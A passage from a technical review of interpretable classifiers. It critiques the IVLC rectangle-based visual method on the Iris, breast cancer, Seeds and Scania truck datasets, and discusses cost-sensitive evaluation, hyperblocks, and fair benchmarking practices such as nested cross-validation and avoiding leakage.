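The user begins by reordering the features until one class lies mostly low on the vertical axes and the other mostly high. The user then picks a threshold k on a vertical axis, and the software moves everything above it further up. With features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

x′ = x if x < k, and x′ = x + r × (width of the plot) if x ≥ k,

where r is a small fraction. For clump thickness in WBC, the chapter uses k = 0.6 and r = 0.1. A score of 6 becomes 0.56 after rescaling and stays where it is, while a score of 7 becomes 0.67 and moves up by a tenth of the plot's width. This opens an empty strip between the two groups. It changes nothing about which cases lie above the threshold, but it makes the split easier to see. The user can also flip a feature, tilt an axis, drag a plot elsewhere or bring one class to the front.

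Next the user draws rectangles, often with a threshold as one edge, and states a rule such as "if the case's point lies in this rectangle, predict class 1". Rules can combine several rectangles with "and", "or" and "not". If a rectangle is mostly empty, the user shrinks it so that the rule doesn't classify future cases in a region without supporting data. The user then reorders the features and repeats the process on the cases that no rule covers, until the rules cover every case.

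On the Iris dataset, one rectangle separates setosa from the other two species in the first round. The second round uses different pairs of features to separate versicolor from virginica. The resulting classifier works like the rule lists described earlier, because later rules apply only to the cases left over.

Adding boxes until every case is covered risks overfitting. Kovalerchuk and Phan (2021), in *Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates*, applied a similar box method to all of WBC. Four boxes correctly classified 602 of the 683 samples. Classifying the other 81 took nine more boxes, one of them for a single sample, with rules that excluded cases lying in up to seven other boxes. Kovalerchuk and Phan describe these extra rules as memorisation and suggest that the smallest boxes be merged into larger ones or their cases left unclassified. Their boxes are also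 harder to read than Wagle and Kovalerchuk's, because the horizontal position in their plots is a running sum of several scores.

### What the automated version automates

A dataset with many features has too many possible orderings to try by eye. Wagle and Kovalerchuk's Coordinate Order Optimizer ranks the features by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), calculated separately for each class and then averaged. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 among benign samples, and a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14 among malignant ones. Its coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.35. The optimizer ranks the feature with the lowest average as the best.

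This is a questionable measure of how well a feature separates classes. It ranks features higher when they vary little within each class but doesn't account for the distance between the classes, so a feature with the same narrow range in both would rank near the top. It also depends on the direction of the scale. If the scale of the feature above were reversed, the means would be 0.8 and 0.3, and the average would fall to about 0.30, although the information would be identical.

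A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining and altering them, then looks for rectangles:

1. It scatters small rectangles at random over the part of a plot where the chosen class occurs. If the sides are 0.1 and the class spans an area of 0.6 by 0.5, it starts with 0.3 / 0.01 = 30 rectangles.
2. It computes each rectangle's purity, the share of the points inside that belong to the chosen class.
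3. It picks pure rectangles whose centres are close together and replaces two of them with the smallest rectangle that encloses both.
4. It repeats the process with the new, larger rectangles.

For example, one rectangle might run from 0.1 to 0.2 on both axes, and another from 0.15 to 0.25 horizontally and 0.3 to 0.4 vertically. Merging them produces a rectangle that runs from 0.1 to 0.25 horizontally and 0.1 to 0.4 vertically. It includes a strip that neither original rectangle covered, which may contain cases of the other class.

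"Computer-assisted" would describe this method more accurately than "automated", because a person still takes part. The user carries out the "mutation" step, which in most genetic algorithms is a random change, by drawing a new rectangle of high purity near one that the algorithm found. The software then merges the two. The search stops when it reaches rectangles of 100% purity or when the user inspects the plot and decides to stop it. The chapter also gives no procedure for choosing the "ands", "ors" and "nots" that join the rectangles into a rule.

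### Two printed rules

The automated rule for Iris has six rectangles, here labelled A to F. To apply it, the reader first rescales each measurement by subtracting that measurement's smallest value in the dataset and dividing by its range. One versicolor flower has a sepal length of 6.4 cm, sepal width of 3.2 cm, petal length of 4.5 cm and petal width of 1.5 cm. Sepal lengths run from 4.3 to 7.9 cm, so the first value becomes 2.1 / 3.6 = 0.58. The others become 0.50, 0.59 and 0.58.

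| Rectangle | Horizontal limits | Vertical limits | Is the flower inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | petal width 0–0.30 | petal length 0–0.20 | no |
| B | sepal length 0.16–0.75 | petal length 0.30–0.70 | yes |
| C | sepal width 0–0.59 | petal width 0.37–0.71 | yes |
| D | sepal length 0.45–0.56 | petal length 0.55–0.70 | no |
| E | sepal width 0–0.45 | petal width 0.67–0.71 | no |
| F | sepal width 0.10–0.30 | petal width 0.50–0.63 | no |

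A flower in A is setosa. Of the rest, a flower in both B and C is versicolor unless it also lies in D, E or F, and all others are virginica. This flower is in B and C and in none of the exceptions, so the rule correctly predicts versicolor. (The chapter's list of limits puts A on sepal length and petal length, but its formula uses petal width, which fits the setosa flowers much better.)

The rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't work as printed. Another versicolor flower measures 6.1, 2.9, 4.7 and 1.4 cm, which scale to 0.50, 0.38, 0.63 and 0.54. It lies in B and C but also in D, so the rule predicts virginica. Several other versicolor flowers also fall in D. Since Wagle and Kovalerchuk report no errors on Iris, the printed formula or one of the limits must differ from what they used.

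The WBC rule is much harder to read. The chapter lists fourteen rectangles on four plots and joins them in a formula with three alternatives. Only eight of the rectangles can affect a prediction. One never appears in the formula. Two serve as exceptions to rectangles that they don't overlap. Three more appear in a condition that is always true, because a sample would have to be in all three to violate it, and two of them have no point in common. Converted back to scores from 1 to 10, what remains predicts a benign sample in any of these situations:

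- Clump thickness and epithelial cell size are at most 5, bare nuclei at most 7 and mitoses at most 8, except when mitoses is 4 to 6 and bare nuclei 3 or 4.
- Clump thickness is 8, epithelial cell size is 4 or 5, and the sample falls in one of three small rectangles for other features.
- Clump thickness is 7, epithelial cell size is 2 or 3, cell shape is 3 to 5 and chromatin is 3.

Applying this rule takes patience, and a doctor would struggle to justify it. The rule can classify a sample with a clump thickness of 7 or 8 as benign, but never one with a 6. It therefore classifies the invented patient from the previous section, who has a clump thickness of 6, as malignant whatever the other eight scores are. More than a dozen benign samples in the dataset also have a 6, so this rule, too, can't be exactly the one that Wagle and Kovalerchuk tested. The exception in the first alternative is just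 as odd, because raising mitoses from 5 to 7, which ought to be a worse sign, can change a sample with bare nuclei at 3 from malignant to benign.

Classifying a case with the three-feature SLIM score for the same data takes one addition and one comparison, and higher scores always point towards malignancy. Both models are interpretable in that a person can do the whole calculation, but it is much harder to explain why the rectangles' boundaries lie where they do.

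### The truck data

The APS dataset was too large for the interactive method, so Wagle and Kovalerchuk used only the automated one. They used the training records and removed four features whose values were all zero. They replaced each missing value with −10% of its column's maximum, so if the maximum was 5,000, the missing value became −500.

SPCVis can show all 166 remaining features as a grid of 83 small plots, but no pattern is visible in it. The authors instead ranked the features, plotted the best four, and added further pairs until they were satisfied with the results, ending with twelve features in six plots. Even then, the classes overlapped heavily in every plot except the first, and no vertical threshold separated them. The genetic algorithm still found high-purity rectangles, but they were tiny and densely packed with lines.

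Two further tools made the rectangles easier to read. Zooming enlarges a rectangle, and averaging replaces all the lines of a class inside it with a single average line. Averaging makes the plot clearer, but the plot is no longer lossless. It hides how far individual trucks lie from the average, and therefore also hides the overlap that made the problem difficult.

The final rule is shorter than the one for WBC. It classifies a truck as having an air pressure fault if the truck lies in one rectangle on each of two plots, in at least one of three rectangles on a third plot, and outside a fourth rectangle on that third plot. The remaining trucks go to a second round with newly ranked features, four thresholds and one more rectangle. In total, the rule uses eleven features, all identified only by Scania's codes.

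### The worst-case fold

Wagle and Kovalerchuk evaluate their rules with an unusual form of ten-fold cross-validation. They argue that random folds try only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to split a table, so the average accuracy may be too optimistic, which is dangerous when errors have serious consequences. They therefore put the hardest 10% of cases in the first fold, the next hardest 10% in the second, and so on. If class A lies mostly high in the plots and class B mostly low, the hardest cases are the A cases that lie low and the B cases that lie high. Wagle and Kovalerchuk expect a model that does well on the first fold to do even better, on average, on random folds.

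The concern about unlucky splits is reasonable, and a test on deliberately difficult cases can be informative, but it is a hard test only if the model was built without those cases. To pick them out, the user has to look at a plot of the whole dataset with the classes in colour, the same kind of plot on which the user draws the rectangles. The procedure would be sound if someone chose ten folds and hid each one in turn while another person or program built new rules from the other nine.

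The chapter doesn't show that this happened. It prints one fixed automated rule per dataset and no rules refitted for each fold, so a reader can't tell how far the test cases shaped the rules. In the Iris data, seven of the eight sides of rectangles B and C lie within 0.01 of the smallest or largest value among all 50 versicolor flowers, so these limits were probably set using the whole class, including the test cases.

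Other papers from the same group at Central Washington University estimate cross-validation results without refitting the model. Kovalerchuk and Phan suppose that the worst WBC fold of 68 samples includes the 16 from the smallest benign boxes, that the model misclassifies all 16, and that the other nine folds are perfect. The average accuracy is then 97.65%. If the model misclassifies the entire worst fold, the average is 90%. In *Non-linear Visual Knowledge Discovery with Elliptic Paired Coordinates* (2021), McDonald and Kovalerchuk reason the same way about 15 Iris flowers. They conclude that rules that are accurate on the full dataset will probably do about as well in cross-validation, and that their software can "simplify or even eliminate" cross-validation.

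This reasoning assumes that nine folds out of ten would be perfect, which cross-validation is supposed to test. Hayes and Kovalerchuk (2023), in *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, did refit a related model for each fold of WBC. When fitted to all 683 samples, the model made two errors. In cross-validation, its variants averaged between 93.3% and 97.6% accuracy, or roughly 16 to 46 errors.

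### From rectangles to hyperblocks

The related model uses hyperblocks. A hyperblock is a box in feature space that holds mostly one class and has a lower and an upper limit on each feature:

m₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ M₁, m₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ M₂, …, m_n ≤ x_n ≤ M_n.

Rectangles B and C of the Iris rule together form a hyperblock in four dimensions. In parallel coordinates, a hyperblock appears as a band across the axes, and a case belongs to it if the case's line stays entirely inside the band.

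*Discovering Interpretable Machine Learning Models in Parallel Coordinates* (Kovalerchuk and Hayes, 2021) builds hyperblocks from the bottom up. Each training case starts as its own block. The algorithm takes two blocks of the same class and forms the smallest block that encloses both. If no case of another class lies inside, it keeps the merged block. For example, two benign samples that score 2 and 4 for clump thickness and 1 and 3 for cell size form a block that spans 2 to 4 in thickness and 1 to 3 in size. A malignant sample with a thickness of 3 and a size of 2 would prevent the merger. When no more such mergers are possible, the algorithm can accept blocks that contain a few cases of other classes, up to a chosen limit.

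Loosening that limit gives fewer blocks but more errors. When Hayes and Kovalerchuk allowed 10% impurity on WBC, the average number of blocks fell from about 17 to 5. In a typical fold, one of the five blocks contained 439 benign samples and 47 malignant ones. Blocks may overlap, so some of those 47 also lay in malignant blocks, but a reader who looked only at the large benign block would take them all for benign.

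Every path through a decision tree is a hyperblock. For example, if all features range from 0 to 10, the path "x₁ above 5, x₂ below 6, x₃ above 2" is a block with limits of 5 to 10, 0 to 6 and 2 to 10. A set of hyperblocks doesn't always form a tree, because all paths in a tree must start with the same question. Hyperblocks are therefore more flexible than a single tree, but a new case can fall outside all of them, or into several with different classes.

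Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, concentrate on making the models shorter. After merging, they apply three simplifications:

1. **Removing limits.** The algorithm widens a block's interval on one feature to the full range. If no training case of another class enters the block, the limit was unnecessary and disappears. The algorithm then tries the next feature.
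2. **Removing blocks.** It assigns each training case to the largest block that contains it, and deletes blocks left with too few cases (fewer than five on WBC).
3. **Joining blocks.** If two blocks differ on only one feature, it combines them with an "or" on that feature. With nine features, this takes ten conditions instead of eighteen.

The block that holds all 50 setosa flowers needs one condition after the first step. On WBC, the largest benign block covers 93.2% of the benign samples with conditions on four features. The largest malignant block covers 31.3% of the malignant samples with a single condition, on chromatin. The complete model averages 9.8 blocks and 28.4 conditions. An earlier hyperblock model of the same data averaged 37.7 blocks with nine conditions each, or about 339 conditions in total, and was about one percentage point more accurate.

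Removing limits goes against IVLC's advice to shrink rectangles that are mostly empty. A block without a limit on some feature makes predictions for values of that feature that none of its training cases had. This may be harmless, but one can't verify that from the training data. The order of removal also matters, because removing one limit can make another necessary. Snyder and colleagues take the order from the weights of a linear classifier and suggest that a subject specialist might choose a better order.

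Snyder and colleagues classify a case that falls outside every block by comparing it with each training case. They count the features on which the two are close, which on WBC means within a quarter of a standard deviation. The five most similar training cases then vote, as in k-nearest neighbours, so this part of the model has no compact rule. On a large set of handwritten digits with 784 features, about 30% of the test images had to be classified this way. The blocks for that dataset had about 1.43 million conditions even after simplification, so a person could trace a single decision but could not read the whole model.

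In the most recent version, the user helps only where the classes mix. Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery*, first train an ordinary classifier that gives each case a score, then find the narrowest interval of scores that contains all its mistakes. Outside this interval, the classifier is right about every case in the data, and simple rules suffice. Inside it, the user studies the remaining cases in parallel coordinates and builds further rules. The user sees far fewer overlapping lines this way, but the rules for the hardest cases then rest on very little data, perhaps a handful of flowers on Iris. They also advise changing the training set if its interval is much narrower than the one for the whole dataset, which means using the test cases to choose the training data.

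## Did a visual classifier match neural networks and random forests on the four datasets?

The visual classifier IVLC, which classifies cases by rectangles drawn on paired-feature plots, matched neural networks and random forests in reported accuracy. Wagle and Kovalerchuk report that it correctly classified every case in Iris and Seeds, 99.71% of WBC and 99.36% of the APS dataset. They conclude that IVLC is on par with its rivals and sometimes better. However, they took the rivals' results from other publications and did not run those models themselves, so IVLC and its rivals were not necessarily tested on the same cases.

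The table lists their comparison. The last column converts each percentage into errors, on the assumption that the model predicted every case once.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | IVLC, automated | 99.71% | 2 of 683 |
| WBC | IVLC, interactive | 99.56% | 3 of 683 |
| WBC | Interpretable model from the same group (2019) | 99.3% | about 5 |
| WBC | Several classifiers (2012) | 97.28% | 19 of 699 |
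| WBC | Support vector machine (2011) | 96.995% | 21 of 699 |
| Iris | IVLC, both versions | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Iris | Earlier visual method by Kovalerchuk (2018) | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Iris | Clustering plus a decision tree (2011) | 98.67% | 2 of 150 |
| Iris | Neural network (2012) | 96.66% | 5 of 150 |
| Seeds | IVLC, both versions | 100% | 0 of 210 |
| Seeds | Deep neural network (2020) | 100% | 0 of 210 |
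| Seeds | k-nearest neighbours (2016) | 95.71% | 9 of 210 |
| APS | Deep neural network (2020) | 99.50% | origin unclear |
| APS | IVLC, automated | 99.36% | 384 of 60,000 |
| APS | Random forest (2019) | 99.025% | 156 of 16,000 |
| APS | Support vector machine (2019) | 98.26% | 278 of 16,000 |

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. In its usual form, an SVM has a curved boundary with no short description, so it counts as a black box.

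The comparison has no neural network or random forest for WBC, and no random forest for Iris or Seeds. The most accurate of the other models on WBC and Iris are interpretable ones from Kovalerchuk's own group. In Wagle and Kovalerchuk's figures, IVLC was more accurate than the neural network on Iris, equally accurate on Seeds and 0.14 points less accurate on APS. Yet they write that it was more accurate on all three. They concede the APS shortfall in the next sentence and argue that IVLC's transparency makes up for it.

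### What the percentages mean in cases

Wagle and Kovalerchuk don't give the size of any rival classifier's test set, so the reported percentages could represent different numbers of errors. The Iris network's 96.66% means five errors if its designers tested it on all 150 flowers, or one if they tested it on 30. The 95.71% on Seeds could mean nine errors on 210 kernels or three on 70.

Both rival results on WBC probably come from all 699 samples, including the 16 with a missing score that Wagle and Kovalerchuk removed. A model's accuracy on a whole table should equal the number of correct cases divided by the size of the table. No number of correct cases out of 683 gives 97.28%, since 664 gives 97.22% and 665 gives 97.36%. But 680 out of 699 is 97.28%, and 678 out of 699 is 96.9957%, which matches the SVM's figure if that figure was truncated. This isn't proof, because an average over folds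 can differ slightly from the accuracy on the whole table.

Those 16 samples might explain part of the difference between 2 errors and about 20, but hardly all of it. A likelier explanation is that the IVLC rules were built using data that included the test cases, since the chapter doesn't show that anyone rebuilt the rules for each fold.

The Seeds rule uses 16 rectangles to classify 210 kernels. Five mark where a variety lies, and the other 11 mark exceptions, one of which has no effect because it lies entirely inside another. Each rectangle has four limits, so the rule has 64 adjustable numbers, plus the choice of which features to pair. A rule this flexible can classify every known kernel correctly and still be less accurate on new ones.

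### Where the truck figures came from

Wagle and Kovalerchuk credit the 99.50% on the APS dataset to a 2020 article by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, *Deep learning fault diagnosis method based on global optimization GAN for unbalanced data*. Its experiments appear to be on bearings, not trucks. In *Collaborative Optimization of CNN and GAN for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021), Ruan, Song and colleagues cite it for its results on faults in a bearing's outer ring. A GAN (generative adversarial network) has two networks: one generates artificial examples, and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. Engineers use GANs to add examples of rare faults to training data.

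According to Ruan and colleagues, the method's accuracy on outer-ring faults fell from 97.79% to 20.95% as the imbalance between common and rare cases rose from 2:1 to 40:1. The APS training file is more imbalanced still, at 59:1. Zhou and colleagues may have run a separate test on trucks, but nothing in Ruan and colleagues' account suggests they did. Until someone traces the 99.50% to a test on the APS dataset, it shouldn't count as a result for that dataset. Leaving it out favours IVLC, because no other figure in the comparison beats IVLC's.

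The random forest and the SVM do come from work on trucks. In *An Empirical Comparison of Missing Value Imputation Techniques on APS Failure Prediction*, Rafsunjani, Safa and colleagues (2019) tried five ways of filling in missing values, each with five classifiers. Beikmohammadi and colleagues list the counts for the best result, a random forest that caught 366 faults, missed 9, raised 771 false alarms and correctly cleared 14,854 trucks. These counts add up to 16,000, the size of the official test file.

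This forest's accuracy is 95.13%, though, so the 99.025% in the 2021 comparison must belong to another version. If Rafsunjani and colleagues tested that version on the same file, it made 156 errors, compared with 780 for the forest listed as their best. They were trying to reduce missed faults, and a more accurate model can miss more of them.

IVLC's 99.36%, by contrast, comes from the 60,000 training records. Always predicting the negative class is 98.33% accurate on those records and 97.66% accurate on the test file, so high accuracy is easier to reach on the training records. This baseline makes 1,000 errors on the training records, and IVLC made 384, or 62% fewer. On the test file the baseline makes 375 errors, and the random forest's 156 would be 58% fewer. The two models are close by this measure, and the forest had the harder task if its designers kept the test trucks out of its training.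 The SVM's 98.26% would be modestly better than the baseline on the test file but worse than the baseline on the training file.

### The cost of a missed fault

Accuracy treats every error alike, whereas Scania's scoring rule does not:

total cost = 10 × false alarms + 500 × missed faults.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository page, the lower amount is for a mechanic's unnecessary check at a workshop after a false alarm, and the higher amount is for a missed fault, which may cause a breakdown. The test file contains 375 air pressure faults, so never flagging a truck would cost 187,500. Flagging every truck would cost less, 156,250, although only 2.3% of the flags would be correct.

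Scania sponsored a competition on this dataset, the IDA 2016 challenge, which awarded its prize to the model with the lowest cost on the test set. Camila Costa and Mario Nascimento won with 542 false alarms and 9 missed faults, a cost of 5,420 + 4,500 = 9,920. Gondek, Hafner and Sampson came second at 10,900 with a random forest, and Garnaik and colleagues came third at 11,480.

The winners made 551 errors in total, so their accuracy was 96.56%. The runners-up reached 96.86% and the third team 97.42%. Ranking by accuracy would have reversed the order of the three teams and placed all of them below a model that never flags anything.

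Wagle and Kovalerchuk do not report how many of IVLC's 384 errors were missed faults. Its cost on the training file could therefore be anywhere from 3,840, if all the errors were false alarms, to 192,000, if all were missed faults. The winners missed 2.4% of the faults and raised false alarms on 3.5% of the other trucks. At those rates, their model would cost about 32,500 on the training file. IVLC would match that only if at most 58 of its errors were missed faults, which means catching at least 942 of the 1,000 faults. It may have done so, but its accuracy of 99.36% is not enough to tell.

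### Building costs into a classifier

The simplest way to take costs into account is to move the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. Suppose a model gives a truck a probability p of an air pressure fault. Leaving the truck alone has an expected cost of 500p, and flagging it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Flagging is cheaper when

500p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 10/510, or about 2%.

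The usual threshold of 50% is far too high here. But a threshold of 2% works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and many models' scores only rank cases by how suspicious they are.

Tian and Zhang (2018), in *THORS*, describe a method for choosing a threshold that needs only the ranking of the scores. They hold back some labelled cases, sort them by score, calculate the total cost with the threshold at each score, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. For example, if five trucks have scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90, and the third and fifth have a fault, a threshold of 0.50 misses the third truck and costs 500. Flagging every truck that scores above 0.03 catches both faults and raises one false alarm, which costs 10, with the same accuracy of 80%.

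Moving the threshold works for any model that produces a score, including interpretable ones such as logistic regression, risk scores and EBMs. The printed IVLC rules give only a class, so they have no threshold to move. A user who wanted fewer missed faults would have to redraw the rectangles, for example by enlarging those that mark faulty trucks.

Two other methods change the training. One alters the mix of cases. Rafsunjani and colleagues found that random undersampling, which throws away some of the common cases, helped to reduce missed faults. Beikmohammadi and colleagues instead create artificial faults. They take a real faulty truck x and a similar one x′ and place a new one somewhere on the line between them:

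s = x + β(x′ − x), with β chosen at random between 0 and 1.

They also remove negative cases whose nearest neighbours are mostly faulty. Together, these steps reduce the class imbalance in the training data from 59:1 to about 2:1.

The other method changes the penalty for each error. Beikmohammadi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with a penalty called focal loss. For a truck with a fault, it is

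−α(1 − p)^γ · log(p),

and for a truck without one it is −(1 − α)p^γ · log(1 − p). They set α to 0.95 and γ to 1.5. A faulty truck with a predicted probability of only 0.1 then adds 1.87 to the loss, while an equally bad false alarm, a sound air pressure system with a predicted probability of 0.9, adds 0.10. The ordinary loss would penalise both by the same amount. The factor with γ also shrinks the penalty for trucks that the model already classifies with confidence, so training concentrates on the difficult ones.

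To find out how much this contributed, they trained the same network with the ordinary loss. It raised 82 false alarms and missed 36 faults. Its accuracy was 99.26%, very close to IVLC's, but its cost was 18,820, almost twice that of the 2016 winners, whose accuracy was nearly three points lower.

### Later results on the truck data

Beikmohammadi and colleagues collected test results from nine other studies and listed their errors and costs. The table below compares some of these results with those from the challenge. The results from other studies include those for a deep network by Taghandiki and colleagues, a linear classifier by Syed and colleagues, and a random forest and gradient-boosted trees by Ranasingh and colleagues.

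| Model, on the 16,000 test trucks | False alarms | Missed faults | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag a truck | 0 | 375 | 97.66% | 187,500 |
| Deep network (Taghandiki and colleagues) | 77 | 137 | 98.66% | 69,270 |
| Linear classifier (Syed and colleagues) | 519 | 30 | 96.57% | 20,190 |
| Random forest (Rafsunjani and colleagues) | 771 | 9 | 95.13% | 12,210 |
| Third place, 2016 | 398 | 15 | 97.42% | 11,480 |
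| Second place, 2016 (random forest) | 490 | 12 | 96.86% | 10,900 |
| Winner, 2016 | 542 | 9 | 96.56% | 9,920 |
| Random forest (Ranasingh and colleagues) | 405 | 4 | 97.44% | 6,050 |
| Boosted trees (Ranasingh and colleagues) | 255 | 6 | 98.37% | 5,550 |
| Transformer (Beikmohammadi and colleagues) | 4 | 6.8 | 99.93% | 3,440 |

Apart from the transformer, the deep network is the most accurate model here, but it missed more than a third of the faults and has by far the highest cost of the models that flag any trucks. The three random forests have costs between 6,050 and 12,210, so the same type of model can have twice the cost in one study as in another. The studies also handled the rare class differently: Rafsunjani and colleagues discarded common cases, while Ranasingh and colleagues generated artificial faults. A comparison between an interpretable model and a forest could easily measure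 such differences in training data instead of the effect of interpretability.

The transformer has the lowest cost in the list, but its low number of false alarms on the test file is hard to explain. On the training file, it raised false alarms on 0.70% of the trucks without an air pressure fault. At that rate it should have raised about 110 on the test file, but it raised only 4, even though models usually do somewhat worse on new cases. With 110 false alarms the cost would be about 4,500, still lower than that of the boosted trees. An earlier network by Oh and colleagues has an equally surprising result, with no false alarms and 8 missed faults. Beikmohammadi and colleagues doubt that result because Oh and colleagues released no code and because their counts on a different dataset added up to 1,671 cases when there were only 1,567.

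In 2016, the organisers scored the contestants' predictions on the test file, while later researchers could score their own. Later researchers could therefore try many versions on the test trucks and publish the best, which would make their reported costs lower than their costs on new trucks.

Of the models in the table, only the linear classifier might be readable by a person. Its misclassification cost was about twice that of the winning entry of 2016 and 3.6 times that of the boosted trees. This is the clearest sign of a real gap on any of the four datasets, but it is weak evidence against interpretable models in general. Syed and colleagues trained their classifier to maximise AUC, a measure of ranking that does not include Scania's costs, and a weighted sum of up to 170 coded features is hardly readable. The table also has no EBM, optimal tree or short risk score, and it omits IVLC because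 Wagle and Kovalerchuk reported neither its cost nor its result on the test file.

### Breast cancer again, with ordinary cross-validation

Four years after the IVLC chapter, the same group published a more conventional test on WBC. Snyder and colleagues tested their simplified hyperblocks with ten-fold cross-validation. They compared the average with those of several standard models, using figures from an earlier hyperblock study rather than rerunning the models. The error counts below are approximate because they are converted from these averages.

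| WBC model | Average accuracy | Errors in 683 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperblocks, earlier version | 97.74% | 15 |
| Random forest | 96.91% | 21 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 96.91% | 21 |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 96.77% | 22 |
| Simplified hyperblocks | 96.62% | 23 |
| SVM | 96.33% | 25 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 95.44% | 31 |
| Decision tree | 93.53% | 44 |

The simplified hyperblocks made about two more errors than the random forest and one more than the neural network, but about half as many as the decision tree. Differences of one or two errors are weak evidence of which model would do better on new patients, especially when the models may have been tested on different folds. In the ten-fold hyperblock test, the number of errors in each fold ranged from zero to five, and accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 100%.

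These results make IVLC's 99.71% accuracy look even less plausible as an estimate for new patients. IVLC made two errors, while every model in the table made at least 15. If random folds gave an even higher average, as Wagle and Kovalerchuk expected, IVLC would make at most a tenth as many errors as a random forest on these samples.

The earlier version of the hyperblocks is the most accurate model in the table. It beats the forest by 0.83 points, or about six samples, so on these figures the accuracy gap on WBC is negative. But it uses about 339 conditions, while the simplified version uses about 28. Snyder and colleagues say that this simplification adds at most two or three misclassifications, but their own averages differ by 1.12 points, which is seven or eight of the 683 samples.

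Much shorter models do about as well. Ustun and Rudin's two-feature score had a 3.4% error in its own ten-fold test, so it also misclassified about 23 samples. The folds were different, so the results are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign that the 28 conditions predict better than two scores and a threshold.

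## What makes a comparison fair?

A comparison is fair if every model gets the same cases, the same information and the same effort, and if the researchers settle the rules before they see any results. A table assembled from separate publications, like the one in the 2021 IVLC chapter, can't meet these conditions. Each step of the protocol below prevents a particular error.

| Step | Error it prevents |
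|---|---|
| Use identical splits for all models | One model gets easier test cases |
| Tune inside nested cross-validation | Test cases influence the settings |
| Give every model the same tuning budget | A neglected rival looks weak |
| Fit all preprocessing inside each fold | Test cases shape the inputs |
| Choose a metric that reflects real costs | A model with expensive mistakes ranks first |
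| State a size limit for the interpretable model | An unreadable model counts as interpretable |
| Choose the datasets before seeing results | The datasets favour the expected winner |

### Tuning without the test cases

Most algorithms have settings that the user must choose, such as the depth of a tree or SLIM's penalty per feature. Users typically cross-validate many settings and keep the one with the lowest error. That error is too low as an estimate for new cases, because the chosen setting probably did well partly by chance.

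Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect on artificial data with nothing to learn. Each dataset had 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random features, so every classifier's true error was 50%. They tuned a support vector machine by cross-validation. On 38% of the datasets, the best setting had a cross-validated error below 30%.

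Nested cross-validation avoids this by using two layers of folds. On WBC, the analyst sets aside a tenth of the samples and uses five-fold cross-validation on the other 615 or so to pick the best setting. The analyst then trains a model with that setting on all 615, tests it once on the tenth set aside, and repeats the process, setting aside each of the other nine tenths in turn. With 200 candidate settings, this requires training 10 × (5 × 200 + 1) = 10,010 models. The result estimates how well the entire procedure works, including tuning, and the chosen setting may differ between folds. In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimate came very close to the error on independent samples.

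Cross-validation needs more repeats on small tables because results from a single division into folds are noisy. For its smallest tables, the BeyondArena benchmark, introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026), uses 20 rounds of three-fold outer cross-validation and five rounds of five-fold inner cross-validation. On Iris, that would mean fitting 60 × 25 = 1,500 models for every setting tried.

Nested cross-validation is awkward for a classifier that a person draws by hand, because the person can't forget the cases from the first fold while drawing rectangles for the second. A simpler safeguard is to leave one test set unplotted until the rules are final.

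### Equal effort

Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. TabZilla, a 2023 benchmark, tuned each model with at most 30 settings and a single validation split. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, retuned two of its models on the same 36 tables, with 100 settings and five-fold cross-validation. The average rank of a plain neural network improved from 10.79 to 2.1, ahead of every original result. Boosted trees improved from 5.56 to 1.77. Several later papers had compared new methods only with TabZilla's published figures. Tschalzev and colleagues point out that a researcher could have beaten those figures without any new method.

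Failing to tune the interpretable model can inflate the accuracy gap, for instance when a CART tree with default settings is compared with a carefully tuned forest. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried 200 random settings, plus the default, for nearly every model in their *TabArena* benchmark. Where possible, they agreed the range of settings with the model's developers. However, some EBM runs continued past the one-hour time limit, which slightly favoured the EBM.

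More tuning does not always help. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from several large studies. In about 10% of cases, the search selected a configuration that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. They consider this a particular concern for small datasets.

### Leaks that favour one side

Leakage means that information from the test cases reaches the model during training. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured its effects on 2,047 two-class tables by running a correct and a faulty procedure on the same folds. Rescaling the features on the whole table before splitting it, a mistake textbooks stress, had almost no effect on AUC. Choosing the best of ten configurations by their test results raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and by more on small samples (0.083 with 100 cases and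 0.068 with 200). By this measure, IVLC's rescaling of whole datasets probably did little harm, and drawing rules with the test cases in view is the more serious problem.

Some leaks affect the accuracy gap because they help one kind of model more than another. A random forest's results vary from run to run because it uses random numbers. In Roth's data, reporting the best of 100 runs added 0.026 to a forest's AUC and nothing to logistic regression's, which is the same on every run. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a fifth of the test cases into the training data of eight tables. This raised the forest's AUC by 2.55 percentage points and logistic regression's by 0.65.

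Other leaks favour the simpler models. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each table, then used the labels of all cases, including the test cases, to select the 25 features that looked most useful. This raised logistic regression's score by about 2.5 points and the forest's by 0.74, compared with selecting features from the training data alone. On a two-class version of Iris, the average gain across models was 4.94 points.

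*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) warns that preprocessing choices can also act as tuning. For example, a researcher tunes on the test set if they try five ways of filling in missing values with each of five classifiers and report whichever of the 25 combinations scores best on that set.

### Metric and model size

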